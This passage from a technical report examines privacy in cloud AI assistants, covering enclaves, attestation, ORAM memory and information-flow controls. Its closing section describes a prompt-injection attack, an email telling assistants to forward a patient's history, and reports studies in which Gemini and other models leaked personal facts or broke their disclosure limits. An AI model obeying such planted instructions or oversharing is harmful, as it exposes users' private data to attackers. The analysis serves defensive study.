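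The phone then checks the signature and compares the measurement with a public log, an append-only list of approved software versions. The phone refuses any software that is not in the log, which makes it hard for the provider to prepare a special version for one person. A logged program can still be harmful, so somebody has to obtain the program that matches the measurement and examine it.

The phone must also check that the attestation is recent. Meta's attestations originally contained neither a timestamp nor a random number from the phone. According to Trail of Bits, an attacker who broke into one enclave could have reused its attestation indefinitely to collect messages on a fake server. Meta now ties each attestation to a random number from the current connection. The auditors also found that the system accepted whatever security patch level the chip's firmware reported, so an old,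 vulnerable version could pass as an updated one. Phones now check the level against a certificate signed by AMD, the chip maker.

After these checks, the phone encrypts the request with a public key from the enclave. Only the matching private key, which stays inside the enclave, can decrypt the request. The provider's load balancers, which distribute requests among servers, can pass on the referral letter but not read it. This protection fails if someone extracts the private key, or if the phone accepts a key that doesn't belong to the enclave it checked.

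Apple, Google and Meta also try to hide who sent the request. A relay run by another company removes the phone's internet address, and an anonymous token shows that the request comes from a legitimate user, so an attacker who controls one server can't easily direct a chosen person's requests to it. Apple makes this harder still by encrypting each request for only a small group of servers. For some features, WhatsApp uses the relay only while it selects a server, and Meta may see the user's address after that. Relays also don't remove names from the request itself, such as the patient's name that normally appears at the start of a referral letter.

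The enclave decrypts the request, runs the model, encrypts the answer and discards the data. Apple's servers also create new random storage keys at every restart and do not keep the old ones, which makes any data left on the disk unreadable. This technique is called cryptographic erasure. Meta's enclaves have no database, and the phone resends the earlier part of a conversation with every new message. Someone who breaks in later should find no trace of earlier requests.

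Error logs and crash reports could still preserve some personal data. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, a review of Google's system by the security company NCC Group. Google deliberately crashed three programs while the reviewers watched by screen share, and none of the programs saved a copy of its memory. However, Google's developers could still see the programs' error messages. Google replied that it automatically removes user data from these messages, but the reviewers had to take this on trust.

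### What outsiders can check

The table compares the systems as of late 2026. Anthropic's entry describes a published design and not a product.

| System | Hardware | What outsiders can inspect | What it retains after a request | Outside reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | Apple chips; since 2026 also Intel and Nvidia chips in Google's data centres | The software of every production version; some source code | No user data | An audit of the controls for provisioning servers; rewards for researchers who find flaws |
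| Google Private AI Compute | AMD enclaves and Google's own AI chips | Fingerprints of the server software; a public software record | No user data so far; Google plans to add encrypted memory | NCC Group, 100 person-days; independent audit results published with the 2026 update |
| Meta Private Processing | AMD processors and Nvidia graphics chips | Program files, for eligible researchers; not the models or their standing instructions | No messages; filtered logs and performance figures | NCC Group, 115 person-days; Trail of Bits, 12 weeks |
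| Anthropic's confidential inference | Any suitable enclave hardware | The design document, which calls for enclave code that all parties can audit | Nothing that allows later access to the user's data, if the operator follows the design | Not applicable to a design |

Apple gives outsiders the most to examine. It publishes the software, and researchers can run it on a Mac in a simulated server. AppleInsider's *Apple offers Private Cloud Compute up for a security probe* reports that Apple also released the source code of the component that creates and checks attestations. But Apple allows itself up to 90 days to publish a version after logging it, so a harmful version could handle requests for weeks before researchers saw it. The log makes secret changes risky for Apple because the evidence stays public, but it may not prevent the first users' data from being exposed.

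Apple also designs the phone, the server chip and the operating system, so a user who distrusts Apple has few independent parties to rely on. This changed somewhat in June 2026, when Apple began running its most demanding requests in Google's data centres. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, attestation for the critical components depends on keys from at least two independent vendors. A public ledger lists the hardware, but Apple still approves all the software. Apple phased in these protections over the summer, so early users of the preview did not have all of them.

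Google's 2025 design required users to trust the company more directly. The phone encrypted data for a key held by one internal Google system without checking the attestation itself, and another system, Borg Prime, decided which servers could use that key. Anderson and colleagues concluded that this gave strong protection against rogue employees, but that Google could expose data if it decided to do so "as a whole organization". Their review excluded the AMD enclave platform and the phone apps. At the time, Google published fingerprints of its server programs but not the programs themselves.

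In September 2026 Google published an updated technical brief, a tamper-proof record of its server software, and independent audit results. Pogorelec (2026), in *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users*, reports that phones will be able to verify the software before sending personal data. That would remove one of the reasons users need to trust Borg Prime. Google's planned memory would keep data between sessions, and stored data is harder to protect than a request that the enclave soon discards.

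Meta divides the work among more companies. AMD and Nvidia make the chips, Fastly runs the relay and Cloudflare keeps the log. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, updated October 2026) acknowledges that the log is a simple list. It isn't a Merkle tree, in which each node above the entries is a hash of the nodes below it, so that changing any entry changes the hash at the top. Outsiders therefore depend on Cloudflare to keep the list honestly. WhatsApp users can turn on a report that records what their phone sent and the attestation it received, but few people are likely to check one.

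The two audits of Meta's system found 49 problems, 21 by NCC Group and 28 by Trail of Bits, according to heise online's *Writing Help*. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) rates eight of its 28 as high severity. Meta fully fixed 16 of the 28 before launch and partly fixed four. It chose not to fix the other eight, all of low or informational severity, and gave its reasons in the audit report. The audits show that a well-funded team can choose a sound architecture and still make mistakes that would expose messages. Trail of Bits attributed the problems to the way Meta had built the system, and expects other companies to make similar mistakes. The number of problems doesn't show that Meta's system is worse than Apple's or Google's, because the reviews differed in scope and effort.

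*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a reference design by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs, aims to keep both the user's data and the model's weights secret. Developers do not want their weights stolen, which gives AI companies a commercial reason to adopt enclaves. The design lets everyone audit the small program that loads the model, while the weights stay encrypted until they reach the enclave. A company might compile something different from the source code it publishes, so the design recommends a reproducible build, in which anyone can compile the source and get exactly the same program.

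*Opal* (Kaviani, Ozdarendeli and colleagues, 2026) lists Anthropic among the companies that have begun to deploy enclaves. Users of Claude can't tell from the 2025 design whether an enclave handles their requests. Smaller providers may not need to design everything themselves, since *OpenPcc* (2026) presents an open system for running language models on widely available enclave hardware.

### Trust in the chip maker, and side channels

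All of these systems depend on trusting the chip manufacturer, which could build in a hidden way to copy data or sign an attestation for a fake enclave. Anderson and colleagues consider this power unavoidable as long as the hardware handles readable data. The risk is greater when the same company makes the chip and operates the server, as Apple does in its own data centres and Google does with its AI chips. Meta would need a chip maker's help to forge an attestation, and Meta's threat model excludes such collusion.

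An attacker may also learn something without opening the enclave, through side channels. These are indirect clues, such as how long a computation takes or which parts of a processor's fast memory it uses. Side-channel attacks usually require control of the server around the enclave, which the provider has. Kaviani and colleagues list recent research on attacks that exploit interruptions, timing and shared caches in Intel's current enclaves, and note that side channels also remain inside graphics chips. But they regard current hardware as substantially harder to attack than earlier versions.

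The chip makers promise only partial protection. Meta notes that AMD treats some side channels as outside the scope of its enclaves and leaves them to software developers. On the Nvidia chips that Meta uses, neither the graphics memory nor the links between chips are encrypted. Meta says that the packaging and speed of these components make interception difficult, and that nobody sells equipment for tapping the links. It is considering newer Nvidia chips that encrypt the links. Apple says that it guards against side channels by also locking down the software around the enclave and opening it to inspection, rather than relying on the enclave alone.

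An observer outside the server can learn something from the size and timing of requests. The NCC Group team found that Google's system did not pad requests to a standard length, so an observer could tell a short question from a ten-page letter. Timing can also reveal what a user is doing, for example if a request for a summary always follows an incoming email. The team reported that timing in Google's relay might identify users under particular conditions, but rated this hard to exploit. Google replied that it is difficult to match a request to one person when many people are using the system at once. This is reasonable for a busy service, but users have less protection at quiet times.

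### TEE.fail and physical access

Someone with physical access to the server can attack it in more ways. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack on Intel and AMD enclaves in servers with DDR5 memory. Besides physical access, it requires equipment that costs under $1,000 and administrator control of the server's software. The researchers observed the encrypted traffic between the processor and its memory and recovered secret keys, including Intel keys that sign attestations.

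With such a key, an attacker can make an unprotected computer pass as a genuine enclave. A phone that accepts any valid attestation would then send that computer the referral letter. The computer can be outside the provider's data centre, so guards there would not prevent the attack. Intel and AMD replied that their enclaves are not meant to protect against this type of physical attack, and AMD said it did not plan a fix.

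Data centre staff, the provider itself and governments with access to the building can carry out this attack, but a distant thief can't easily do so. An attested cloud is supposed to protect users from the provider, so the chip makers' exclusion of this attack leaves a serious gap that the provider has to fill by other means.

Phones can reject chips that don't belong to the provider. Trail of Bits found that Meta needed tighter control over which processors its system trusted, and Meta now publishes the identities of authorised servers in an external log. A key stolen from another company's machine should fail the check, but a key from one of Meta's own servers would still pass. Apple takes detailed images of its server components before sealing each machine with a tamper switch, and checks the components again on arrival while an outside observer monitors the process. Apple also assumes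 that some attacks will succeed. Each phone encrypts a request for only a few servers and hides the user's identity from the system that selects them, so one compromised server should receive only a small, random share of requests.

### When the approved code misuses data

Attestation identifies the running code but cannot establish that it is free of bugs. In July, Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) announced that Apple had paid Sentry researcher Drinor Selmanaj $150,000 for finding a flaw in Private Cloud Compute. Belfiore (2026), in *Il reçoit 150 000 dollars pour avoir réussi à hacker Apple*, reports that a faulty startup check let Selmanaj write files with the system's highest privileges and then redirect data linked to AI requests to his own machine. The reward is not evidence that anyone stole users' data, but it does show that publishing software helps only if skilled people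 have a reason to study it, which Apple's payments provide.

Correct code can also use data in ways the user would not expect. An approved program could cause one of the failures that Chung and Badhe list, such as mentioning the cough to the user's employer, and its measurement would still match the log. Researchers can look for unwanted behaviour in ordinary code, but they can't read a language model's weights in the same way. Meta keeps its models and their standing instructions private, so the log can prove that everyone gets the same model without revealing what the model tends to do.

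Web search in WhatsApp is an example of data leaving an enclave by design. If a request requires current information, the model writes a search query based on the request and the relevant conversation. The enclave sends this query as readable text to Meta's ordinary servers, which forward it to a search company. A question about a chest clinic could produce a query that names the clinic and a symptom. Meta does not attach the user's identity to queries, limits each one to 100 characters and allows at most five per request. Users can see the queries afterwards or turn the feature off.

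These limits are useful, but a diagnosis and a name fit in 500 characters. A hidden instruction in a message might also cause the model to put private details in a query. Meta states in its list of threats that such instructions cannot expose anything, because features built on the system share data with nobody else. It contradicts this in its description of web search, where it also gives the risk of hidden instructions as a reason for limiting the number of queries.

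Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), an assessment of Apple's design, pointed out that the promise to discard data can hold when a model answers requests but not when the system trains on them, because training retains information in the weights. Apple's description mentions only answering requests. An attestation could help enforce that limit if researchers confirmed that the published program contained no training code.

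### Computing on encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption would avoid the need to trust an enclave, because the server would compute on data without decrypting it. Suppose a user wants to add 3 and 5 on a server without revealing either number. The user multiplies both by a secret number, 7, and sends 21 and 35. The server adds them and returns 56, which the user divides by 7 to get 8. This toy method would be easy to break, but it illustrates the principle.

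A fully homomorphic scheme supports both addition and multiplication. If E encrypts and D decrypts, the server has operations ⊕ and ⊗ such that:

D(E(a) ⊕ E(b)) = a + b

D(E(a) ⊗ E(b)) = a × b

A language model's calculations are mostly additions and multiplications, and the server can use these to approximate the rest. In principle, the phone could encrypt the referral letter, and the server could run the whole model on the encrypted text and return an encrypted answer. The provider would never have a readable copy, even if it owned the chip and could open the machine.

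The obstacle is speed, because real schemes replace each number with a much larger encrypted object, and every operation on these objects takes far more work. Anderson and colleagues judged in November 2025 that the best methods were "many orders of magnitude" (each a factor of ten) too slow for AI. For example, a slowdown of 1,000 times would turn a two-second answer into a 33-minute wait, and a slowdown of 100,000 times would stretch it to more than two days.

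Several independent companies could also split the computation, with each seeing only scrambled data. The user's text would stay secret unless enough of them worked together to recover it. The NCC Group team considered this impractical for AI too. Both this method and homomorphic encryption can already handle small tasks such as creating a digital signature, but running a modern model takes millions to billions of times more computation. Pattern Labs and Anthropic had also concluded that homomorphic encryption was not ready. Apple and Google both extended their enclave systems in 2026, so enclaves are still the practical option for large models.

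### Compatibility with end-to-end encryption

WhatsApp promises end-to-end encryption, which means only the sender and the intended recipients can read a message. The guarantee also covers data derived from messages. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* explains that an outsider should not be able to learn even whether a message contains a particular word. A summary on a company's server would therefore break the promise if the company could read it, even if the original messages stayed encrypted.

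The paper, first released in 2024, concludes that AI features may be compatible with end-to-end encryption under certain conditions. Companies should process messages on users' devices where possible. If they use a server, no third party must be able to see or use the messages, or anything derived from them, without breaking the encryption. The system must also use a person's messages only to fulfil that person's requests. Training a shared model on encrypted messages is incompatible with end-to-end encryption, because other people would then use a model derived from those messages.

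An enclave that works as intended can plausibly satisfy these conditions, but its protection is weaker than that of encryption between two phones. A company that relays an encrypted message does not have the key, whereas in an attested cloud the key and the readable message are both inside a machine in the company's building, so secrecy depends on the chip and the software. Meta itself says the technology is different and requires different guarantees.

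The paper therefore adds conditions about honesty and consent. A company should not advertise end-to-end encryption without qualification if a third party uses message content by default. AI features should generally be off until the user turns them on. Meta's Private Processing fits this advice because it is optional and Meta tells users when a feature relies on it. Meta's web search fails the technical condition when a query includes something from an encrypted message, because Meta and the search company can read the query. Turning search off avoids this problem.

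Consent is harder in a conversation because a message belongs to at least two people. If the friend describes her asthma on WhatsApp and the user asks for a summary, her words go to the enclave even though only the user requested it. The paper lists group consent among the issues companies need to resolve. WhatsApp's Advanced Chat Privacy setting can keep messages out of AI features, but it helps the friend only if someone turns it on before the user asks.

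## Storing a long-term memory the provider cannot read

Attested clouds protect users partly by discarding data after each request, but an assistant with long-term memory has to keep data between requests. To book the clinic visit on Wednesday, the assistant needs a conversation from Monday, which such a server would already have erased.

The phone could store the conversation and resend it with each request, as WhatsApp does with earlier messages. But the phone would then have to hold and search the whole archive, and the user's other devices would need copies. Alternatively, the provider could store years of records in a form that it cannot read.

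### What an encrypted store still reveals

Encryption hides the text of each record but not that someone has read it. An enclave's memory is too small and expensive to hold every user's archive, so the records stay on ordinary disks and the enclave fetches the few it needs. These fetches pass through software that the provider controls, so the provider can log which records the enclave reads and when, known as the access pattern, without attacking the enclave.

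An assistant's search picks records that resemble the request, so the list of fetched records can reveal the request's subject. A provider that knows nothing about the records sees only their numbers, such as 48,113, but it can often work out what a number stands for. Kaviani and colleagues consider the list nearly as revealing as the request itself, which is too strong when the provider can't tell what the numbers stand for.

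Suppose the provider also runs the user's email. A newsletter about asthma arrives, and a second later the memory system writes a new record. If the enclave fetches that record on Wednesday along with three records written on Monday evening, the provider can guess that the user is asking about breathing problems and discussed them on Monday. An attacker could also send the newsletter deliberately to plant a record whose contents they know.

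The enclave could prevent this by loading the user's whole archive for every request, but that is slow and expensive. It could instead fetch decoys along with the records it needs. Kaviani and colleagues criticise *MemTrust* for relying on such a method, because an observer can compare requests. If the enclave fetches the clinic note three times, each time with nine new random decoys, the note will almost certainly be the only record that appears in all three batches.

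### Google's planned memory

On 23 September, Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) presented a "persistent memory layer" that would work across a user's devices. According to Pogorelec, each user would have a separate encrypted database in Google's cloud, and only the user's devices would hold the keys. When the assistant needed the stored data, the device would open an encrypted channel to an enclave, which would decrypt the data in its isolated memory, answer the request, save anything new and re-encrypt the database.

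The new layer was still a plan. Google said the design could eventually let a user, for example, look at assembly instructions through smart glasses and later open them on a laptop. Private AI Compute itself was already running, but without a memory. Google does not appear to have released the new layer by early December 2026.

Between requests, the key is only on the devices, but the enclave needs some form of it to decrypt the database during a request. An attacker who breaks into the enclave in Google's planned system might therefore get years of a user's records, whereas one who breaks into a server without long-term memory gets the requests it is handling at that moment.

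The design also makes background work harder. OpenAI can read the data, so ChatGPT can reorganise its memory while the user is asleep. Google's enclave would have to wait until one of the user's devices was online to unlock the database.

Pogorelec's account does not cover access patterns. If the enclave loads a user's whole database each time, Google learns little more than the database's size and when the user is active. If the enclave fetches only selected records from disk, it needs a way to hide which ones.

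### When the user loses every device

A person who loses a phone can still reach the memory from a laptop that has the key. They also need to revoke the phone's access, because a thief who can unlock it can read everything. If a fire destroys both devices, nobody can decrypt the database the provider holds. Someone whose only device is a phone loses the memory if that phone is destroyed. Neither Pogorelec's account of Google's plan nor the paper on Opal, Kaviani and colleagues' memory system, includes a way to recover from this.

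How much the person loses depends on what else they have kept. The referral letter is still in their mailbox, where a new assistant could read it, but the transcript from the glasses may exist nowhere else.

Users who lose their devices can recover the memory only if a copy of the key exists elsewhere, and each copy is another way for someone else to read the memory. The user can write down a long random code and keep it in a drawer, where a partner might find it. They can also divide the key among friends so that no single friend can use it. Suppose the key is the number 5. The user's software picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line y = 3x + 5. It gives one friend the point (1, 8), another (2, 11) and a third (3, 14). Any two of these points determine the line, which crosses the vertical axis at 5. One point is not enough, because a line can be drawn from it to any possible key.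 Real systems use the same method with very large numbers. Two friends who fall out with the user can still combine their points to recover the key.

Many people would find a PIN easier. A six-digit PIN cannot protect a key by itself, because a computer can try all million possible values almost instantly. Google's encrypted Android backups solve this with a security chip in the data centre that blocks further attempts after a few wrong guesses. Google's technical brief of November 2025 lists these backups among the technologies Private AI Compute builds on, so the company could probably offer something similar for memory keys. The user would then depend on more Google hardware, and a relative who knew the PIN might be able to recover the memory on their own phone.

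The provider could also keep a spare key. That is the most convenient option, but it turns the design back into provider-held memory.

### Oblivious RAM

Oblivious RAM (ORAM) is a way to read and write stored records without revealing to the storage owner which record is being accessed. One common version arranges the records in a tree.

Suppose a user has a million records. The tree has one bucket at the top, two below it, then four, and so on. The bottom row, twenty steps down, has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 buckets. Each bucket has room for four encrypted records, and dummy records fill the empty places. The enclave keeps a private table that assigns every record to a random bucket in the bottom row. A record can be anywhere on the path from the top of the tree to its assigned bucket, or in a small holding area inside the enclave.

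To read the note about the clinic, the enclave takes these steps:

1. It looks up the note in its table and finds that the assigned bucket is number 700,003.
2. It reads every bucket on the path to 700,003. That is 21 buckets, or 84 encrypted records.
3. It decrypts them, finds the note and assigns it to a new random bucket, say number 12,458.
4. It encrypts everything afresh and writes 84 records back to the same path, putting each real record as far down as its own assignment allows.

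The paths to 700,003 and 12,458 share only the top bucket, so the note goes there or into the holding area. The provider sees the enclave read and rewrite one path. The next time the assistant needs the note, the enclave reads the path to 12,458, which looks unrelated to the first. Without the third step, the enclave would read the same path every time the assistant needed the note, and the provider would notice the repetition.

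Hiding the choice of record therefore means reading 84 records and writing 84, when an ordinary database would read one. This is still far less than reading a million. Doubling the archive adds only one level to the tree, or four records to each path, so the number of records read and written grows in proportion to the logarithm of the archive's size.

ORAM hides which records the enclave reads but not how many. Some assistants search by following links, for example from a friend to a conversation, then to a clinic and then to a letter. One question might need two steps and another nine, and the provider could count the steps. Making every question take nine steps would hide the difference but slow down the simple ones.

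### How Opal answers a question

Opal avoids this choice by doing all the reasoning that depends on the user's data inside enclaves. One enclave controls the search, another produces embeddings and a third runs the language model. The provider's disk holds two ORAM trees for each user, one for embeddings and one for the text, which Opal splits into passages of about 50 words.

The controlling enclave also holds a knowledge graph, a network of items and the links between them. Opal's graph contains only labels, such as who took part in a conversation, when it happened, whether it was an email or a meeting, and which project it belonged to. Opal takes these labels from the records' existing metadata, without using a language model. The graph is small enough to stay in the enclave, whereas other memory systems have large graphs because they put facts and summaries in them.

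Suppose the user asks, "Which clinic did my friend mention on Monday?" The language model turns the question into filters for the person and the date. These filters, applied to the graph, rule out most of the archive. The controlling enclave then ranks the remaining passages using compressed versions of their embeddings, which it keeps in its own memory. It has not yet read either tree.

The enclave then reads exactly 200 full embeddings from the first tree and ranks them more precisely. It reads exactly 10 passages from the second tree and gives them to the language model, which writes the answer. Every question causes both reads, in the same order and at the same size, whether it is about a chest clinic or a football score.

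Opal gets only one attempt, so a wrong filter could exclude the answer. The model therefore rates its confidence in each filter, and Opal loosens or drops the doubtful ones. If too few passages remain, Opal drops the person filter first, then the project, then the record type, and also widens the date range. It also follows links between record types, because a decision made in a meeting may appear only in the email sent afterwards.

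The provider could also replace the stored data with an older copy. If the user corrected their list of medicines on Tuesday, Monday's copy would still decrypt, and the assistant might send the clinic the wrong list. To detect this, the user's device keeps a counter that goes up with every request. The enclave ties the counter to fingerprints of both trees and stops if they don't match.

The counter makes it harder to use several devices. Kaviani and colleagues treat all of a user's devices as one and leave open how a phone and laptop would agree on the counter's current value. Restoring a phone from an old backup would bring back the right key but an outdated counter, so the enclave would reject the phone's requests.

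### Maintenance without extra reads

To maintain the memory, the system has to remove old records, reorganise its search index and write summaries. Each of these jobs would normally cause reads that the provider could see. If a burst of maintenance always followed a busy day, for example, the provider could tell which days were busy.

Opal maintains data it has already fetched. Every ORAM read brings unrelated records into the enclave along with the ones the user needs. Opal checks whether any of them have expired or are in the wrong part of the index, and fixes those before writing them back. Kaviani and colleagues call this "oblivious dreaming". The provider sees the same reads whether or not the enclave repaired anything.

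Records expire after a set number of operations, where an operation is one question or one saved item. Ignoring rounding, the formula is:

lifetime = N / (w · c · η), where η = 1 + (1 − w) ln K

N is the number of passages the store should hold, w is the share of operations that save something, c is the average number of passages per saved item, and K is the number of passages Opal reads to answer a question. The factor η shortens the basic lifetime because Opal renews a record whenever it retrieves that record to answer a question. For a store of 1,000 passages, where 90% of operations save one passage each and K is 10, η is about 1.23 and an unused record lasts about 900 operations. The provider can already see or calculate all these numbers, so it learns nothing new from the lifetime.

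Kaviani and colleagues set the lifetime to about a year. This could be a problem for health information, since the record of a penicillin allergy that the user mentioned once, two years ago, might have expired. Opal reduces the loss by summarising recent passages after every five saved items and storing the summary as a new record. In a simulation of three years, summaries made up 16.7% of the store but 39.6% of the passages that Opal selected for its answers.

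Opal's accuracy in the simulation was 7.33 percentage points lower with expiry than when nothing was deleted. Discarding old passages to limit the size of the store accounted for 5.88 of those points, and delaying repairs to the index accounted for the other 1.45. The privacy technique therefore reduced accuracy only slightly here.

### What the tests found

Kaviani and colleagues compared Opal with embedding-only search. A language model judged whether the retrieved passages contained the correct answer. Opal did 13 percentage points better, and with Google's models it succeeded on 60.5% of questions. Graphiti, a memory system that hides nothing from its host, reached 56.9%. Opal retrieved no worse than Graphiti despite its privacy protections, but both systems failed on about four questions in ten.

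The mix of questions in the test probably helped Opal. Four of the seven question categories depended on the time, person, project or type of record, which are the filters in Opal's graph. The gains were 27 to 30 points on questions about a person and 23 to 24 on questions about time. Earlier research shows that people search their own records in these ways, but not that they do so as often as such questions appeared in the test.

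The main comparison for speed and cost was with a secure baseline that loads the user's whole encrypted archive into the enclave for every operation.

| Measure | Opal | Secure baseline | Opal's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to answer a question | 2.32 seconds | 6.78 seconds | 2.9 times |
| Time to save an item | 0.94 seconds | 8.51 seconds | 9 times |
| Questions answered per second | 1.89 | 0.146 | 13 times |
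| Items saved per second | 16.41 | 0.557 | 29 times |
| Data transferred per question, with 524,000 records | 1.71 MiB | 4.55 GiB | 2,700 times |
| Yearly infrastructure cost for a million users | $1.40 million | $21.13 million | 15 times |
| Yearly cost including AI models | $5.21 million | $24.93 million | 4.8 times |

The paper's headline figure of 29 times the throughput combines questions and saved items, and is based on a user who saves almost 200 items for every question. That ratio may be right for glasses that record all day, but someone who mostly asks questions would see a gain closer to 13 times. Opal costs one fifteenth as much only if one leaves out the AI models, which cost the same in both systems.

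The baseline is also easy to beat, because it moves gigabytes of data to find ten short passages. A provider deciding whether to adopt Opal would care more about the comparison with the same system without protection, which answered a question in 1.48 seconds. Hiding the access pattern added 0.84 seconds. That delay is modest for an assistant booking an appointment, though it might be noticeable in a spoken conversation.

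The speed and accuracy figures come from different set-ups. Kaviani and colleagues measured speed with a small open model running in enclaves, and that model was less accurate than Google's. Nobody has yet shown 60.5% accuracy and 2.32-second answers in one protected system. An unnamed major AI provider has evaluated Opal and is considering its techniques for a service with millions of users. Two of the paper's five authors list Google DeepMind as an affiliation, but that doesn't show that Google is the provider or that its planned memory uses Opal.

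### What the results depend on

All the personal data in these tests was synthetic. The researchers generated the events with a statistical model in which one event makes others more likely, so a meeting leads to emails and a message to replies. Language models then wrote the contents. One simulated year contained 126,000 messages, 50,000 emails and 873 meetings. The flow of activity is realistic, but the labels are unusually tidy. In a real archive, the friend might appear under a nickname in one app and a phone number in another, and Opal's filter for her name could miss half of what she said. The tests also left out photographs and video.

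The privacy proof assumes that nobody can see or alter what happens inside an enclave, so it does not cover the side-channel and physical attacks that researchers have carried out on such hardware. Since the user's device sends its secret with every request, an attacker who defeated the enclave could obtain the key to both trees. The proof also doesn't rule out the provider deleting the data or refusing to serve it.

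Even if the enclaves are sound, the provider can tell whether the user is asking a question or saving something, identify the user from network traffic, and see when each request arrives. The paper's formal list of what Opal reveals does not mention timing. Opal makes messages the same size, but requests may not all take the same time, so a question that takes the language model longer might stand out.

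In the clinic example, the provider would see a burst of saved items on Monday evening and a question on Wednesday morning. If it also ran the user's email service, it would see a message to a chest clinic a few seconds after the question, and could guess what the question was about without reading the memory.

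## Sharing only what a task needs

Encryption and enclaves can stop a provider from reading what an assistant remembers about a user, but they do not control what the assistant tells other people. Even with these protections, the assistant could tell a chest clinic's receptionist that the user is in therapy.

An assistant can share more than a task needs even if it had permission to read everything it used. Suppose the user lets it read their health history, which includes a therapist's notes, so that it can list their medicines for the clinic. The permission covers the notes because it applies to the whole history, but it doesn't limit what the assistant does with them afterwards. Setting that limit requires a separate permission to use a particular fact for a particular purpose.

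### The five parts of an information flow

Contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, is one way to specify such permissions. It describes every flow of information by its sender, recipient, subject (the person the information is about), type of information, and conditions of transfer. A condition might be that the recipient keeps the information confidential, or that the law requires its disclosure. A flow is appropriate if all five match the norms of the setting in which someone first shared the information.

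The table applies this to the clinic visit. The sender in every row is the user, acting through the assistant.

| Information | Subject | Recipient | Condition of transfer | Appropriate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free on Thursday from 10 to 11 | User | Receptionist | To book the visit | Yes |
| Insurance number | User | Receptionist | To bill the insurer | Yes |
| Therapy notes | User | Receptionist | None that the user agreed to | No |
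| Current medicines | User | Chest doctor | In confidence, for treatment | Yes |
| Asthma | Friend | Chest doctor | None that the friend agreed to | No |

*Beyond Disclosure* (2026) compares this theory with the GDPR's purpose limitation rule, which requires companies to collect personal data for specified purposes and restricts incompatible later uses. The two overlap, but a purpose doesn't specify all five parts. For example, the receptionist and the doctor both handle data to treat the patient, but only the doctor needs the list of medicines.

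The theory does not specify the norms, and people disagree about them. Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *PrivacyAlign*, paid 599 people to judge messages that AI models wrote in invented situations. Two people judging the same message agreed 78% of the time on whether it leaked sensitive information. No general rule will suit everyone, so an assistant also has to know its user's preferences.

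### Tokens, routers, labels and confirmation

Developers can enforce limits when the assistant requests data, when the store returns it, when the assistant tries to send a message, and when the user approves that message.

An assistant requests data with a scoped token, which gives access only to certain data and expires after a set time. The design in *Puda* uses OAuth 2.0, a common standard for letting one service use data held by another. The user tells the assistant where to find an access-control program. That program asks the user to approve access to specific data and issues a token, which the assistant presents to a second program that holds the data. Different organisations can run the two programs. The developers designed this part but did not build it.

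Expiry, like revocation, does not affect data the assistant has already copied. A token is only as precise as its categories, so a token for "health" covers the therapy notes as well as the medicines. Stanford HAI leaves open whether permissions should apply to a subject area, a purpose, a role or a single session. Permission by purpose would be closest to contextual integrity, but the store cannot check that the assistant's stated purpose is the real one.

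A context router is more precise because it selects individual facts and can remove part of a fact. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a colleague who needs to know that someone is unavailable from 10 to 11, but not that the reason is a medical appointment.

A router that only looks for forbidden words will miss a fact expressed in other words. *Privacy Disclosure Control Benchmark (PDC-Bench)* (2026) tested eleven models that had instructions about how much detail they could reveal. They broke the limit in 10% of the cases where they could have, and text matching would not catch 62% of these violations. The models did worst when the task called for the restricted information, such as describing someone's career without giving details of the job. They pointed out this conflict in only 1.6% of such cases.

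With information-flow labels, an ordinary program rather than the model determines whether a message can be sent. Each stored item has a label that lists who may receive it, and anything the assistant derives from several items inherits all their restrictions. Before the assistant sends a message, the program checks whether the message's label lists the recipient. If only the user and the therapist may see the therapy notes, the program blocks any message to the clinic that draws on them, even if the model classifies them as relevant.

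The program cannot detect which parts of a prompt influenced a sentence. If the calendar and the therapy notes were both in the prompt, the program has to either block even a harmless sentence about Thursday or rely on the model's account of where that sentence came from. A router that keeps the notes out of the prompt avoids this problem.

Checks outside the model also need accurate information about people and their roles. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) tested a checker called Sentinel that had a complete description of the setting. It raised very few false alarms but missed some of the violations that human reviewers identified. A checker in a real household or clinic would have much less information.

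The assistant can also show the user each message before sending it, because the user may know something that no rule covers, for example that the receptionist is a neighbour. But people who have to approve every message may stop reading them. The preview must also include everything that will leave the device. In *MPCI-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that handle pictures, an average of 59% of image leaks came from attaching the image alone, so a text preview would not have revealed them.

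### Instructions hidden in retrieved text

A language model receives its instructions and its data as the same kind of text, so it can mistake data for instructions. Chung and Badhe write that attackers can plant instructions in places such as documents, web pages, emails, calendar fields and screenshots. Suppose an email in the user's mailbox contains an instruction for assistants to add the patient's full history to any clinic request and send a copy to another address. The assistant finds the email while searching for the referral letter and follows the instruction. Its token is valid, so the store releases the history. Security researchers use the term "confused deputy" for a program that has been tricked into misusing its legitimate authority.

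Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026), in *FORGETMENOT*, tested Gemini for this kind of disclosure. They invented people with up to 83 personal facts each, told Gemini these facts in earlier conversations, and later had it send emails to outsiders. The conversations that led to the emails did not contain these facts, but Gemini revealed 59 of the 83 at least once, including a home address and emergency treatment after a miscarriage. Its overall leakage rate was 31.9%, but it leaked only about 10% of identifiers such as passport numbers.

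The researchers present this test as an example of an attack using text written for that purpose. It shows that such an attack can work, but it is poor evidence of how often Gemini overshares in ordinary emails. They ran the test only on Gemini and call it a proof of concept.

Even without an attacker, pasted text can also change what an assistant stores. Jarin and colleagues gave five assistants documents that happened to contain phrases such as "remember", followed by an unrelated request such as drafting an email. The share of facts stored was about 25 percentage points higher for Copilot and 16 points higher for Claude than when the same facts appeared in ordinary conversation. In a later task, the assistant could then disclose a fact that the user had only wanted it to summarise.

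Telling the model to ignore instructions in retrieved text is a weak defence, because it relies on the same model that the attacker is trying to fool. A label checker is safer because it follows fixed rules and does not interpret the email. It would block the copy to the unknown address, but it might not stop the assistant from sending the clinic too much if the labels allow the clinic to receive health data.

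### How much detail does personalisation need?

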